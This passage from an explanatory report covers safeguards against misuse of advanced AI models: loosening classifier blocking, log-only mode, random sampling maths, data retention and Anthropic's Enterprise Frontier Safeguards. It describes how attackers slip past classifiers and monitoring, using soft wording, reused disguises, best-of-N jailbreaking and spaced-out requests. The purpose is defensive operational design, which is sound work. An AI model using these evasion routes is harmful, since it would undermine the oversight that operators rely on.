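An external review could partly solve this. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request one for any risk report. It didn't request one for this report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about a later model, similarly finds it highly concerning that Anthropic hadn't asked third parties to verify its claims about chemical and biological risk.

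The public version of the August report is also incomplete. Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the section on misaligned models, and the review criticised the company for redacting an entire incident that it rated among the most informative. That incident concerned the models' behaviour, not the contractors, but the redaction means readers can't treat the published failures as a full list.

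One company's disclosure also can't show how common such gaps are. Anthropic says it publishes its failures partly so that other developers will look for the same ones, but according to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. The other companies may have better controls, or they may not have searched their contractors' traffic.

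## What can stay switched on when blocking is off

The setting that exempted Anthropic's contractors turned off both blocking and logging. An operator who wants to spare some users from wrongful blocks can instead turn off blocking but keep logging, or stop blocking requests on one subject but keep blocking them on others.

| Change | What it saves | What it still catches |
|---|---|---|
| Loosen one category | Wrongful blocks in that category | Attacks in the other categories, before the answer |
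| Raise the threshold | Wrongful blocks on mildly suspicious requests | Blatant attacks, before the answer |
| Log without blocking | All wrongful blocks, and the delay if the check is asynchronous | Attacks the classifier recognises, after the answer |
| Reroute to a weaker model | Dead ends, though the user loses the better model | Attempts to get the stronger model's help |
| Review a random sample later | All wrongful blocks, the delay and most of the computing | Repeated misuse, eventually |

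Loosening one category is usually the best first step, because a specialist's wrongful blocks tend to concern one subject. Suppose a bank's malware analysts send 100,000 requests a month and the classifiers wrongly block 5,000, of which 4,800 are about malware. Loosening the malware category removes 96% of the wrongful blocks and leaves the biology checks on.

Raising the threshold helps people whose requests look only slightly like an attack. A web developer who asks why a login form accepts wrong passwords might score 0.6, while a request for ransomware scores 0.98. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets the developer through and still blocks the ransomware. It helps much less with a penetration tester's request for a working exploit. Karne found that classifiers flagged softly worded attacks less often, so those are also the first attacks that a higher threshold lets through.

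In log-only mode, the classifier scores every request and the software records the score without acting on it. Someone then has to read the log. If the bank's classifier still flags 5,000 requests a month, reviewing them at two minutes each takes 167 hours, about one full-time job. Reviewers can save time by grouping flags by user and starting with unusual changes.

Log-only mode suits text better than actions. In November 2026, AWS announced a preview of Bedrock checks that take the earlier conversation into account, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026). When the security check runs before an agent's tool call, the application can stop the call, ask the user to confirm it or only log it. The bank could log questions about malware but require confirmation before the agent sends a file. Confirmation protects an honest analyst from hidden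 instructions, but a dishonest analyst can simply approve the transfer.

Rerouting requests to a weaker model doesn't require vetting users, so it works even for users the provider knows nothing about. Attackers still get whatever help the weaker model offers, which increases as providers upgrade that model.

### Checking the category before the person

A cybersecurity classifier usually has to judge whether a request is dangerous, which depends partly on who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that the classifier identify only the kind of knowledge an answer contains, and that a separate lookup then check whether the user may have it.

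Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to help a virus evade the immune system. The proposed system would handle it in three steps:

1. The model starts to answer, and a classifier labels the answer as advanced virology.
2. The software checks whether the user has the credentials for that category, such as a confirmed post at a recognised research institution.
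3. If so, the answer continues and the system keeps a log for audits. If not, the answer stops and the user learns which credentials they would need.

When the classifier is unsure of the label, the system lets the answer continue, with extra logging and later review. It refuses clearly harmful requests from everyone.

This design should make it harder to split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, because each piece could still receive the virology label. But the label would also cover many harmless questions, so a student without an institutional position could be refused answers that a danger classifier would have allowed. Stolen accounts also remain a problem, because the thief gets the credentials attached to them.

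The paper describes no experiments. Wybitul leaves open which categories to use, how to verify people and how to keep false positives low. Providers could try the idea with ordinary output classifiers. Anthropic's access tiers already combine verified identity with permitted kinds of work.

Wybitul's more speculative proposal is to build the classifier into the main model through gradient routing, a training method in which chosen examples update only a chosen part of a model. A small module would learn advanced virology, and a gate would activate it whenever the model needed that knowledge. The gate's activation would serve as the label and require almost no extra computation.

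Researchers have used gradient routing to create specialised modules in smaller models, but Wybitul acknowledges that the gated design still needs testing in larger ones. The developer would also have to choose the categories before initial training, so adding one later could be expensive unless researchers adapt the method to fine-tuning.

### What a random sample can catch

An operator can also store traffic, choose some requests at random and examine them after delivery. If an attacker sends n harmful requests, the chance of catching at least one is

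1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

where s is the share of requests that the operator samples and d is the chance of recognising a harmful request in the sample. With 5% sampling and 90% detection, s × d is 4.5%.

| Harmful requests sent | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

Sampling will probably detect a campaign of 50 harmful requests, but it will almost certainly miss an isolated one. It can't prevent harmful answers, because the model has already responded by the time a request is checked. On average, an attacker would get about 22 harmful answers, up to and including the first one the operator catches, plus any that arrive before someone acts on the alert. Raising the sampling rate to 20% reduces that average to between five and six.

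The formula assumes that the requests are independent. An attacker who uses the same disguise every time breaks this assumption. A 90% detection rate might mean that reviewers recognise nine disguises out of ten and always miss the tenth. The chance of catching the 50-request campaign would then be

0.9 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) = 83%

and it could never rise above 90%, however many requests the attacker sent.

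It is better to sample single requests than whole conversations. If all 50 requests are in one conversation, an operator who samples by conversation has only a 5% chance of selecting it. Reviewers still need context, which they can get by opening the conversation around each sampled request.

A 5% sample of the bank's requests is 5,000 a month, again too many for analysts to read in their spare time. GuardReasoner, the slow classifier that writes out its reasoning, could check them in about 66 minutes at 792 ms each. Analysts would then read only the requests it flagged.

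If the operator can afford to score every request, log-only mode is much better than sampling alone. With the same 90% detection rate, it would flag a single harmful request 90% of the time, twenty times as often as the sample would. Random sampling can still find attacks that the log-only classifier misses, if reviewers check the sample by a different method.

### Why later review conflicts with zero data retention

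Nobody can review traffic later unless someone has stored it. Under zero data retention, the provider doesn't keep requests or responses once it has replied. Live classifiers still work, but the provider can't sample last week's traffic or search old conversations after discovering a gap, as Anthropic did with its contractors.

Customers have good reasons to want zero retention. Rules restrict who may see a law firm's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports. Each additional company that stores the data also means new contracts and another place it could leak from.

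However, some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one works. A stolen key may also produce requests that look ordinary individually.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with its most capable models be retained for 30 days. As of early December, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires otherwise. According to its *API and data retention*,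 it may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention.

Anthropic predicted that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and it has made several exceptions.

- Other Claude models can still run with zero retention. Anthropic keeps the classifier results even then, so it can count an account's flags without having stored all the text.
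- A company with zero retention can turn on storage for one workspace and leave the others unchanged.
- Eligible companies can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications. Live classifiers continue to run, and Anthropic may withdraw the arrangement.

Anthropic's cybersecurity programme also requires retention by default, which is sensible because its members get looser blocks. But an organisation exempt from the retention rule can join and keep zero retention for internal work. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because Anthropic then loosens live blocks and gives up most later review for the same traffic.

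The conflict was worse on Amazon Bedrock, where AWS blocks requests to models that require storage if the customer has set retention to "none". To use Fable 5 at its launch, customers had to choose a mode that let AWS retain their data and share it with the provider, although Anthropic says data retained on Bedrock stays within AWS.

The cybersecurity programme, which allowed looser blocking, was harder to offer on Bedrock because Bedrock didn't support human review of automated safety flags. Anthropic therefore limited the programme there to organisations exempt from the usual retention rule.

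### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's proposed solution is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which stores the data with the customer. Anthropic announced EFS in September and opened a public beta to eligible organisations on 23 November 2026, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

With EFS, the live classifiers run as usual. The system then writes an encrypted record, which can include prompts, answers and the model's reasoning, to the customer's own cloud storage. The customer controls the encryption keys and access rules. Metz reports in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that automated software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks.

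If a scan finds something, the software creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, this contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, and the customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the conversations. On Bedrock, AWS operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

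This is a good compromise for detecting stolen keys and runaway agents, because the customer wants to find them too. It is weaker when the customer's management is involved in the misuse, because Anthropic would then have only an alert and whatever the customer chose to report.

EFS covers live requests, not files or batch results that Anthropic stores for other features. Anthropic doesn't accept new batches in an EFS workspace, so companies must run them elsewhere under ordinary storage rules. Under the older zero-retention arrangement, Anthropic accepts batches but keeps the data for 29 days, though a customer might assume that nothing is stored.

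A patient attacker might also avoid detection by spacing out requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't said how long a period of traffic the software analyses at once. The data is retained for 30 days, but each scan may not compare all 30.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, but the cloud provider bills for storage and data transfer. The larger cost is the staff the customer needs to investigate alerts. The customer should also find out in advance how to open a flagged transcript, since Exame reports that staff can't read the protected records directly.

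EFS works on Bedrock in the beta, but Anthropic still described Bedrock support as forthcoming in its rules for the cybersecurity programme. Bedrock customers should check before relying on EFS to join the programme.

OpenAI offers eligible customers zero data retention for its most advanced models. Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its systems process them. A classifier that reads the text would then have to run inside the protected system.

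### An exemption record for one application

Somebody needs to write down what the operator has switched off and check that everything left on still works. Here is a record for the bank's malware assistant, which 12 analysts use to investigate suspicious files.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The head of malware analysis, or her deputy when she is away |
| Purpose | Finding out what captured malware does |
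| Category loosened | Malware analysis only |
| Traffic covered | The 12 named analysts, in a workspace that nothing else uses |
| Expiry date | 31 March 2027, when normal blocking returns unless the bank renews the exemption |
| Checks that remain | Blocks in other categories, an injection check on every file, and human approval before the assistant sends anything |
| Stored evidence | Every malware score, 30 days of conversations, and a review of a 5% sample |
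| Coverage tests | Three harmless requests every morning |
| Flag counts | Weekly, by analyst and by application |

The owner should be a person rather than a department, so that there is someone to call. Knowing the purpose helps reviewers recognise misuse that the classifier allows. For example, if an analyst uses the malware assistant to examine a spouse's laptop, the request may look exactly like ordinary work, but it has nothing to do with the bank.

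The injection check matters even more here than in most applications, since criminals wrote many of the files.

A separate workspace keeps the exemption from spreading. Anthropic advises organisations with several levels of access to keep each in its own workspace, role or cloud account. On AWS, a company can enforce a similar rule for data retention. InfoQ (2026) describes a policy that requires zero retention across the organisation, except for specific accounts with an approved use case and a signed data agreement. This is useful because new accounts get the default automatically, so someone has to decide to make an exception.

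The exemption should also end automatically on its expiry date. If the date only triggers a reminder, a busy owner can ignore it and the exemption will continue. To avoid cutting off analysts during an investigation, the software can warn the owner a month ahead and let a second manager grant one short extension.

### Testing that the remaining checks still run

The bank sends its three test requests through the same workspace and login method as real traffic. The antivirus industry has long used a harmless test file in a similar way.

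- **A harmless request from a category that should still block**, chosen because the classifier reliably flags it. The software should refuse it.
- **A harmless malware question with a high score.** The assistant should answer it, and the score should appear in the log.
- **An ordinary question about a spreadsheet.** The assistant should answer it without a flag.

The malware question would have exposed a gap like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms within a day, because the model would have answered it while the log stayed empty. A monthly test would take 15 days on average to reveal a new gap.

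A provider may mistake tests of its classifiers for misuse, so the bank should agree on the tests with its provider first. OpenAI, for example, can block an individual user's identifier after a serious violation and says it can't currently unblock one. The bank can test its own classifiers as often as it likes.

A daily test finds a total failure quickly but often misses a partial one. If 1% of requests skip a check at random, one test a day will take 100 days on average to hit the fault. Comparing the number of requests with the number of recorded scores is much more sensitive to partial failures. If the workspace handled 100,000 requests and the log holds only 99,000 scores, 1,000 requests went unscored. The bank can do this itself for its own classifiers, but for the provider's classifiers it needs the provider's help if the provider returns only refusals.

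The bank should count flags separately for each source of traffic, because flags from a busy application can hide the fact that another application has stopped producing any. If flags are independent, an application that normally produces three a day will have a day with none about 5% of the time, but almost never a week with none. For an application that normally produces one flag a month, a week with none is normal, so the bank has to rely on its tests.

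To count by user, the application has to attach the same identifier to every request. OpenAI warns that identifiers don't carry over between its services or sessions. If an application sends one with text requests but not with image requests, the count will miss part of the user's activity.

### What this costs a small team

The bank might need 16 hours to set up the record and tests, three hours a week to review flags and samples, and two hours for each quarterly renewal. That is 180 hours in the first year, or $14,400 at $80 an hour. If wrongful blocks cost $2,500 per analyst per year, as in the earlier example, exempting all 12 analysts saves up to $30,000 a year. The savings cover the cost of supervision once about six analysts use the exemption, before counting any risk of misuse.

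A start-up with two analysts would lose money running such a system on these figures, and it may have nobody to answer an alert at night. This is a serious objection to asking every customer to run one, and EFS makes the problem worse by giving the customer more of the work. A large bank already employs people to investigate alerts. For a small firm without strict privacy duties, the ordinary 30-day storage rule may protect it better, because the provider's reviewers can examine the flags.

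A small team can also do less, with just a one-page record, an automatic expiry date and a scripted daily test. Setting these up might take eight hours, and checking the results might take 15 minutes a week. That comes to 21 hours a year, or about $1,700, which is less than the assumed cost of wrongful blocks for one analyst. The team would detect a broken classifier quickly but would probably miss a careful insider, so it should loosen blocking only for a narrow category and leave every other block on.

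Providers could reduce the cost further by building the expiry dates, test requests and flag counts into their consoles. Anthropic's console already enforces some conditions for exempt workspaces, including limits on users in its upper tiers. If an organisation exceeds its limit, Anthropic suspends the exemption in every workspace until the number falls. Every administrator counts towards the limit, so a small team that adds one during an emergency could lose its exemption when it needs it.
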